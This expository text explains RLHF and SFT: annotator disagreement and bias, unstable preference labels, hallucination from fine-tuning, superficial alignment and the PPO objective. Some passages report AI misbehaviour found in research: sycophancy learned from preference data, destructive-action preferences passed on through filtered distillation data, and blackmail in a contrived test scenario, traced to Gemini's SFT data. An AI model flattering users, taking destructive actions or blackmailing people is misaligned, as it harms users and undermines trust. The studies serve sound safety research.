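An annotator who prefers the longer answer may be rewarding its extra information. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation called for answers that were not "overly long or rambling" and did not repeat information from the question. By that standard, a preference for length is a bias when the extra words add nothing. A developer could test for this bias by padding an answer with restatements and asking annotators to compare the two versions. If some annotators consistently want a full explanation and others want one line, that part of the difference in their labels is disagreement.

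If annotators are meant to judge whether a response answers the question correctly, marking it down for its dialect is a bias, because responses with the same content should do equally well. But one sample request listed by Ouyang and colleagues asks for sentences in Standard American English, and there an annotator should mark down a response in another dialect.

It is harder to show that annotators are the source of such a bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested whether reward models prefer White Mainstream English to African American Language, and noted that little was known about the role of preference data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared reward-model scores for matched texts in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Reward models scored words found only in the African American texts higher in isolation, but penalised the dialect in full reasoning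 problems, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. Yang also found that base models, which no annotator had yet influenced, already processed the two dialects differently. A reward model could therefore acquire a dialect preference from its base model rather than from the labels. Showing that annotators caused the preference would require giving them the matched texts and recording their choices.

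Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an analysis of existing preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. If the labels are meant to measure truth, favouring such a response when the user is mistaken is a bias. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions required a good answer to correct a false assumption in the question, such as that a politician had gone to prison. If the same labels are meant to measure the user's immediate satisfaction, they may be accurate. Training on them may make the model sycophantic, meaning that it habitually agrees with the user.

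Developers' instructions can shift annotators' labels in the same direction. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and annotators may have rewarded hedging even where the answer was obvious.

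**A shared political stance.** Suppose 80% of annotators favour a tax, users are evenly split, and everyone prefers responses that support their own side. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time. If the developer then hires only from the 80%, agreement rises to 100%. The labels are now more biased relative to users' preferences, even though the usual signs of quality have improved. The developer could instead aim for even-handed responses, and a one-sided response would miss that target even if the whole public agreed with it.

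### Who labelled for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues checked how often candidates agreed with them, scored the candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, though the final choice was subjective. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used the question about cultural groups to assemble a team with broad knowledge.

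Screening annotators by their agreement with the researchers removes careless people, which reduces noise. It also favours people who share the researchers' views, which reduces disagreement and may add to a shared bias. The two effects are hard to tell apart.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Ten identified as Southeast Asian and six as white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. The percentages are rough because so few people answered, and those who didn't may have differed. But the group clearly wasn't a cross-section of any country, or of the people who now use language models.

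The annotators who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, while held-out annotators, who supplied none, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The higher agreement among the held-out annotators is surprising because they had not been screened. The screened annotators may have paid attention to subtler faults, on which people differ more, or the held-out annotators may have relied on some obvious feature of the responses.

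Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns the preferences of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The 2.8-point gap suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team rather than specific to individuals. However, the test cannot distinguish a shared standard of quality from a bias that all five groups share.

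### What an agreement rate of 72.6% can mean

Three very different teams of annotators would all produce InstructGPT's 72.6%.

In the first, every pair of responses has a better member and every annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2(0.726)-1}}{2} = 0.164.$$

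So everyone errs at random 16.4% of the time, and all the disagreement is noise.

In the second case, no one makes accidental errors, but a fixed fraction $f$ of a large pool always gives the opposite answer from the rest. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both belong to the majority or both to the minority, which happens with probability $(1-f)^2 + f^2$. This is the same equation as in the first case, so $f$ is also 16.4%. In a team of 40, that would be six or seven people.

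In the third, annotators are unanimous on a fraction $c$ of the pairs and toss a coin on the others. They agree on all of the first kind and half of the second:

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.452.$$

Here 45.2% of the pairs have a clear winner, and the labels for the remaining 54.8% carry no information.

| | Random errors | Fixed dissenters | Coin-flip pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
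| Two annotators agree | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| One annotator repeats an earlier choice | 72.6% | 100% | 72.6% |
| How many annotators split on one pair | About 84 to 16 | About 84 to 16, always with the same minority | Unanimous on 45.2% of pairs, even on the rest |
| Best possible accuracy at predicting one label | 83.6% | 83.6% | 72.6% |

The bottom row assumes that the predictor does not know which annotator gave the label. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models would be about as good as possible if the annotators were tossing coins on half the pairs, but 11 points below the maximum if they were making random errors. Under random errors, taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate from 16.4% to 7.2%, but more labels don't help with coin-flip pairs because neither response is the true winner.

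A developer can tell these teams apart by collecting many labels for each pair, recording who gave them, and asking some annotators to label the same pair twice. Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator label most comparisons, to save money. None of these measurements would reveal bias, because the agreement rate would be exactly the same if every annotator had chosen the opposite response every time.

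The agreement rate also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, human judges agreed 44.0% of the time when only exact matches counted, and 90.0% when anything short of opposite choices counted. In many of the mismatches, one judge called a tie. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between similar responses but dropped them when training the reward model.

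There is some direct evidence for each cause. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Differences between annotators cannot explain the changes, because each person's choices were compared with their own earlier ones. However, the sample is very small, and the pairs differed mainly in whether the model had used personal information, which people may be unusually undecided about.

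*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives evidence that annotators differ in stable ways. It examines 100 cases of conflicting labels from each of two datasets and finds recurring reasons for the conflicts. Annotators disagreed about how to lay out an answer, matters of taste, whether the model should have refused, and which of two refusals was better. These reasons make carelessness alone an unlikely explanation, although nobody re-tested the annotators to see whether their views held. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, was first released without its most disputed examples, so that release showed more agreement than there was among the annotators.

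### Whether labels record preferences at all

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference to report, but *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not. It draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, giving answers that political scientists call non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Annotators can also be consistent but interpret the same question differently, for example when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

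The evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated models' responses during conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Because they looked only at inconsistent labels, these counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The conversations also differed, and someone rating the exchange as a whole might reasonably give a polite closing reply 100 after good advice and 50 after bad.

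In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show the difference between noise and bias. For a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the two average ratings were only 1.1 points apart because the individual changes cancelled out. For a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% changed their rating by that much, and the averages were 14.9 points apart. If the two reactor prompts really are equivalent, the wording shifted the annotators as a group, and adding more annotators would not have removed that shift.

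Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured each annotator's inconsistency within a theme as the variance of their ratings divided by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. They then simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others, so removing the inconsistent half made the labels stricter.

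The published 18.6% seems to include label flips from both filters. The detailed results list 17 prompts whose label flipped when only the consistent half remained, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11.3%, while the two counts together come to 18.7%. PluriHarms also deliberately selected prompts that divide people, and the labels on such prompts flip most easily when the annotators change.

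A more basic problem with the inconsistency measure is that it compares ratings of different prompts. A theme such as self-harm can include one person asking how to avoid a danger and another asking how to cause it. An annotator who rates the first at 10 and the second at 90 may get a high inconsistency ratio for noticing the difference. So the filter may remove some of the more discerning annotators, and the higher ratings of those who remain aren't necessarily more accurate.

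A defender of RLHF can also point out that the data are ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. It may be easier to say which of two answers is better than to rate one out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that comparisons can be unstable too, but less so when the difference seems large.

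Another defence of the labels is that even held-out annotators clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which would have been very unlikely if the labels had carried little information. This is convincing for ordinary requests but weaker for contested values, because only 7.7% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. A reward model could learn almost nothing reliable about such prompts and still do well overall.

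Defenders can also propose better statistics, such as a separate reliability estimate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a standard noise model handles random variation but not a pattern in which the less consistent annotators are also more lenient. However, they did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labels would improve one. Their results are a good reason to ask some annotators the same question twice, which they estimate would add 5 to 10% to the cost. The results do not show how much of the preference data behind any deployed model reflects no real preference.

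### Strain and working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that the same annotators could become more or less biased as their working conditions change. People who work under sustained strain, or who spend their days reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical help. Such changes would add noise if they were brief and varied from person to person, but they could push labels in one direction if a whole workforce shared the same conditions for months.

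Suppose annotators make a fraction $f$ of the labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more validating response by $\delta$. The overall probability then rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the validating response an advantage of $\log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$ instead of zero. Collecting more labels under the same conditions leaves the shift at three percentage points.

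Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Ordinary quality checks would miss the problem, because annotators who change together still agree with each other.

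This is still a hypothesis, and its authors present it as one. They chose the numbers for illustration. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare chatbot responses, and no study they cite shows that strain changes preference labels. Their proposed pilot study would test whether their measures of emotional style work on the outputs of public models, but even a positive result would not identify strain as the cause.

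All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey were glad to have done the work, and 17 thought the pay was fair. Annotators on other teams, or those who did not answer, may still have been under strain. A direct test would follow individual annotators over time and check whether they favor validating responses more as they see more distressing material, after allowing for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. The companies and vendors that employ annotators hold the records needed for this test.

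## What imitation training copies from its examples

SFT trains the policy to reproduce good and bad demonstrations alike, in proportion to how often they occur. The policy also picks up features that nobody meant to teach, such as a confident tone about facts it hasn't learned.

### Matching the distribution of the demonstrations

Suppose annotators write 100 demonstrations for a contested question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Sixty recommend an option and 40 survey the main views without choosing. If the policy recommends an option with probability $q$, this choice contributes an average loss of

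$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A policy that recommended an option 90% of the time would have a loss of 0.98, and one that always recommended an option would have an infinite loss, because it would assign the 40 surveys zero probability. The ideal SFT policy therefore recommends an option 60% of the time and surveys the views 40% of the time.

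The same holds for whole responses. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the proportion of demonstrations for prompt $x$ that give response $y$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the demonstrations are. Training cannot change it and can only shrink the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the policy equals $p$.

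Because the loss doesn't measure quality, the ideal policy is only as good as the average demonstration. If a judge would give the recommendations 4 out of 10 and the surveys 9, the policy's answers would average 6, the same as the annotators' answers, even though many of the demonstrations would score 9.

Real training only approximates this target. Few prompts have 100 demonstrations, so the policy has to learn the proportions from similar questions. A short run leaves it partway between the base model and the demonstrations, and a very long one makes it memorise individual answers. The sampling method can also change the proportions. If one early token settles whether the response will recommend an option, always choosing the most probable token turns a 60/40 split into 100/0.

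### Uneven authorship

The distribution of the demonstrations is a mixture of what their authors write:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(y\mid x).$$

Here $p_a$ describes how annotator $a$ answers, and $w_a$ is the share of the demonstrations that $a$ wrote. If one of ten annotators writes half the examples, that person's style gets half the probability.

Uneven authorship could produce the 60/40 split by itself. Suppose the prolific annotator, who wrote half the examples, always recommends an option, and each of the other nine does so 20% of the time. The share of recommendations in the data is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. If every annotator had equal weight, it would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. A policy trained to imitate this data would recommend an option most of the time, even though nine of the ten annotators usually don't.

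Collecting more demonstrations in the same proportions leaves the result at 60%. A developer who records authorship can cap each person's contribution, or divide each example's weight by the number of examples its author wrote, which brings the target back to 28%. The result is noisier, however, because the policy then depends heavily on the few examples from occasional contributors.

A detail of the training code can skew the mixture in a similar way. Suppose recommendations are 50 tokens long and surveys are 200, and the code divides each demonstration's loss by its length. At the token where the two kinds of answer first differ, each recommendation now counts four times as much as each survey. The share of recommendations that minimizes the loss rises from 60% to 86%.

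### Features nobody meant to teach

An annotator might recommend a car ban in three brisk paragraphs with no hedging. The model learns the answer's length, tone and certainty along with the recommendation. It can also learn a political stance this way, as models do from public instruction datasets such as WildChat and Alpaca.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a simplified linear model in which several tokens can share a meaning. It proves that if those tokens start out equally likely and the reward depends only on meaning, reinforcement learning gives them identical updates, so no preference among them develops. SFT does create a preference, because each demonstration contains one particular wording. The theorem requires a reward that ignores style, but a reward model fitted to people's choices may well respond to it.

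A demonstration can pass a correctness check and still contain unwanted material. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a question about how much of a wall Heidi can paint in 9 minutes if the whole wall takes her 45. One model-written response gave the correct answer, a fifth, and then added an unrelated discussion of spelling. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this response, and SFT then trains the model on the spelling discussion too.

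Fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activity in ways unrelated to the task. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four separate tasks and compared its internal activity before and after with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into features people can often interpret. After training on logical inference, the raw activity in a late layer kept a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but the similarity of the features fell to 0.56. That drop probably overstates the effect, because the features switch on at a threshold, and a small shift in activity can switch many of them on or off. Some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task.

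### Confidence about unknown facts

Imitation can go wrong even when every demonstration is true. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointed out that a demonstrator may know things the model doesn't. A person who already has the relevant information answers without asking for it, and a model that imitates them does the same. Because the model lacks the information, it guesses, and it states the guess as confidently as the person stated a fact. When the model knows more than the demonstrator, it learns to look things up unnecessarily.

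Suppose annotators answer 90% of a set of factual questions and write "I don't know" for the rest, while the model knows half the answers. If which answers the model knows is unrelated to which ones the annotators know, the ideal SFT policy attempts 90 of every 100 questions and guesses on 45 of those.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, his example was a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. A demonstration that answers *Solo* teaches the model to give answers it has learned if the base model already learned the title, but to produce a plausible title if it didn't. Annotators can't avoid this by being careful, because they don't know what the model has learned. Schulman proposed including demonstrations of expressing uncertainty or admitting an error, then using reinforcement learning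 to teach the model when to do so.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each of a set of short factual questions many times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

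The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. Test accuracy changed almost linearly with the number of examples learned. Learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the dataset lowered it by about 0.8 percentage points, and learning the same number of known examples raised it by about 0.7. In the worst case, a model trained for 50 passes on only unknown facts correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right.

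Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With half the training set unknown, the resulting model answered 55.6% of the test questions after 50 passes and got 61.8% of those right, or about 34% of the whole test. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 38.8% right. The new model gave far fewer wrong answers, but it also declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

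*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports Schulman's account more directly. It finds that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in its unfamiliar training examples, so changing those responses changes how the model answers such questions.

Later work has challenged Schulman's explanation for the loss of old facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models. Accuracy on facts a model had known fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but not when training used only known facts. They then taught a model facts about invented places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers. If the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds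 should cause it. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were random identifiers. Names of intermediate similarity caused a drop between the two.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model stores similar names in similar ways, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts what it has stored about Milan slightly towards Greece. They reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by adding a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, a more realistic case, ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak. The penalty cut the drop to 1.7 points without making the model less helpful.

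This is good evidence about why models forget, but it leaves much of Schulman's argument unrefuted. He was concerned with what a model does when it has never known the answer, whereas the experiment tested questions the model used to answer correctly. A defender could also say that a habit of guessing learned on random identifiers might not carry over to real cities, and that it would carry over more as the names became more realistic. The graded result fits both explanations. Under either explanation, developers should avoid training for many passes on facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 team matched its fine-tuning examples to the model's existing knowledge.

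### How small errors compound

During SFT, the policy predicts each token from the correct text a demonstrator wrote before it, but in use it continues its own text. After a mistake, it has to continue from a point that the demonstrations seldom cover, because people usually delete their mistakes before submitting an answer.

Suppose the policy makes an error at 1 token in 1,000 and, in the worst case, never recovers, so every later token is also bad. A 100-token response then contains about 4.9 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token response about 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad tokens because a longer response gives the policy more chances to make an error and has more tokens after it. If the policy recovered immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

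Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake among the main sources of false statements. A model that has written a wrong date may base an argument on it, because it learned to predict consistent text. In the car-ban example, an opening such as "The city should" commits the response to a recommendation, and the rest gives reasons for it.

Demonstrations that contain a mistake and its correction can teach a model to recover from mistakes. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the policy's own text, can also teach this, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rechecking of its steps suggests.

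### Does SFT teach only style?

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023), a team led by Meta, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in May 2023: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. They supported this by fine-tuning a base model on just 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and responses in a consistent style, and no preference labels. People judged the responses of the resulting model, also called LIMA, equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

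These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so people still preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. LIMA was also weaker where the right behaviour isn't mainly a matter of format. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Later studies found that models do learn style quickly, but take longer to learn other things. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only the final step, in which a model turns its internal state into token probabilities. This reproduced the safety behaviour of a fully trained model but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of facts in the examples also matters. With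 identical formats, models reached 43.6% accuracy when trained on facts the base model only sometimes got right, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

Much of the dispute was about what "superficial" means. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it by the length of the shortest program that uses the base model to reach a chosen score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they report the shortest programs they found. Before adaptation, the three base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

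Under this definition, the hypothesis holds up well. It is also compatible with the finding that reasoning keeps improving, because a good score takes very little information but the last few points may take much more. Some base models needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits raised scores little, although the post-training data had included examples of the same tasks.

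SFT can still matter for bias, because a change that adds little information can decide what millions of users read about a contested subject. Whether to recommend an option or survey the views is a yes-or-no choice, which takes at most one bit to record. The 4,358 bits that raised the mathematics score could in principle record a stance on more than 4,000 questions.

### Biases that were already in the base model

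A fine-tuned model's bias may come from its demonstrations or from its base model, and examining the finished model alone won't show which. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where a choice changes because the same facts are worded differently.

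The models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

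So the base model mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score, and the groups overlapped a great deal. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so their training text may not explain the whole difference. Fine-tuning still changed the size of the biases. One measure tests whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the models kept those directions when the datasets were swapped, so the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning brought out.

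*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports a similar result about sameness of output. Its researchers added chosen metaphors to LIMA's training examples and fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on the modified set. The added metaphors could reveal or strengthen an existing tendency to converge on one idea, but they could not create a new tendency.

These results suggest that distribution matching explains only part of the policy's behaviour. The loss sets a target only for prompts like those in the training data. On other prompts the policy generalises, and how it does so depends heavily on the base model. Cognitive biases are especially likely to come from the base model, because few demonstrations deal with them directly. A demonstration about the car ban states a position outright, so the annotators should have more influence on the policy's answers about it.

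### Demonstrations written by models

When a model writes the demonstrations, SFT trains the student to match the teacher's distribution of answers. If the teacher recommends an option 60% of the time because of its own annotators, a student trained on its answers will tend towards 60% too, even though those annotators wrote none of the student's training data. If the developer collects only the teacher's most probable answers, the student may learn to recommend that option every time. A teacher that has been through reinforcement learning also passes on the behaviour its reward model scored highly.

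Schulman predicted that training a small model to imitate ChatGPT would teach it to invent more facts, because many of ChatGPT's answers rely on knowledge the small model lacks.

Removing the teacher's visible faults may not stop the transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on examples from a teacher that preferred destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the destructive ones. A language model then audited the remaining 1,200 examples and found one more to delete. Over three runs, the average transfer was 35.5% before the audit and 41.8% after it. Results vary so much between runs that this difference isn't meaningful, and small differences in similar experiments deserve little weight. In one run, removing that one example moved the figure from 8.8% to 27.8%.

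### The Google DeepMind experiments

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) examines why deleting bad examples from Gemini's SFT data worked so poorly. A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had traced most of the model's safety-relevant behaviour to its base model and SFT together.

The study covered three traits: negative emotion when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong, date confusion (doubting that the year was really 2026 while summarising documents from that year), and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Gemini 3 Flash showed all three after its normal SFT, while Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not. Olmo's blackmail result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model almost never noticed the opportunity.

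The main experiment used 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and four sets of responses to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set, so only the teacher changed.

Date confusion and blackmail depended on which teacher wrote the responses. Both persisted with Gemini's responses and disappeared with the original Olmo ones, and with the other two teachers the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's. However, students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever teacher wrote the responses, which suggests that something about Gemini's own SFT prompts contributed to it.

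The researchers next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini examples and varied more. They then chose particular prompts, which for date confusion were the 734 where either model's response mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion |
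|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo | No |

Replacing the responses to about 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts barely helped. The researchers saw the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts where either model had played a role. They suggest that Gemini passes on a general readiness to play roles, and that this leads to the blackmail.

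They also tried other sets, including refusals and responses that mentioned being in a simulation. None changed date confusion more than a random swap would, but nearly all affected blackmail. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail.

The traits can't already be fixed in the base model, because changing the training responses removed two of them. Subliminal learning, which passes traits between models through unrelated data, is also ruled out because it occurs between models with the same starting parameters, and this teacher and student had different ones. Two explanations remain. The leftover Gemini responses may contain mild versions of the trait that the filter missed, or the student may infer a general character from them and adopt traits the responses don't show. The researchers call the results preliminary, and each mixture had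 only one training run, but the contrast between replacing and deleting responses appeared for both traits.

### Cleaning the demonstrations

The loss doesn't cover deleted prompts, so the policy's answers to them depend on what it learns from the remaining examples. In the car-ban example, deleting only the 60 recommendations would work on similar questions, because the 40 surveys would remain and the ideal policy would always survey the views. Deleting every demonstration about contested questions is riskier. If the same annotators give brisk advice on everything else, such as recipes and careers, the policy may well give brisk advice about the car ban too. DeepMind's filter carried this greater risk because it removed whole prompts and left no better answers to them.

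A developer who finds a bad pattern should therefore usually write new responses to the affected prompts. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) compares excluding responses with rewriting them in robotics, where some of a teacher's responses relied on memory that the student didn't have. Excluding them from training raised the student's success rate from 18.1% to 55.2%. Rewriting them, and keeping the versions that a judge accepted, raised it to 64.6%. Part of that gain came from more data and a longer run, but after a similar number of training steps, the success rate was still 60.2% with rewriting and 55.2% with exclusion.

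Replacing responses has its own risk, because the model can pick up the new author's habits. It makes sense to take the new responses from a teacher or annotator that doesn't show the trait, and then to test the trained model for it directly. The experiment with destructive agents showed that counting the flagged examples left in the data is a poor substitute for that test.

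## How the starting policy constrains PPO

In the classic pipeline, PPO starts from the SFT model, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from it. How much of the SFT model's behavior remains depends on the size of the penalty, the reward and how long training runs.

### The roles of the SFT model

PPO starts with the SFT model's weights, so its first responses are the SFT model's, and it uses that model as its reference policy. The SFT model usually also wrote many of the responses that annotators compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the common practice of building the reward model from the SFT model too, by adding one layer that outputs a single number.

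Different models can fill these roles. InstructGPT's reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public question-answering datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started it from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model. Lambert points out in *Regularization* that the reference policy can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The penalty then protects the effects of that earlier training.

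### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, PPO tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward. The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

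$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

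The best policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Substituting this back into the objective gives, for any policy,

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

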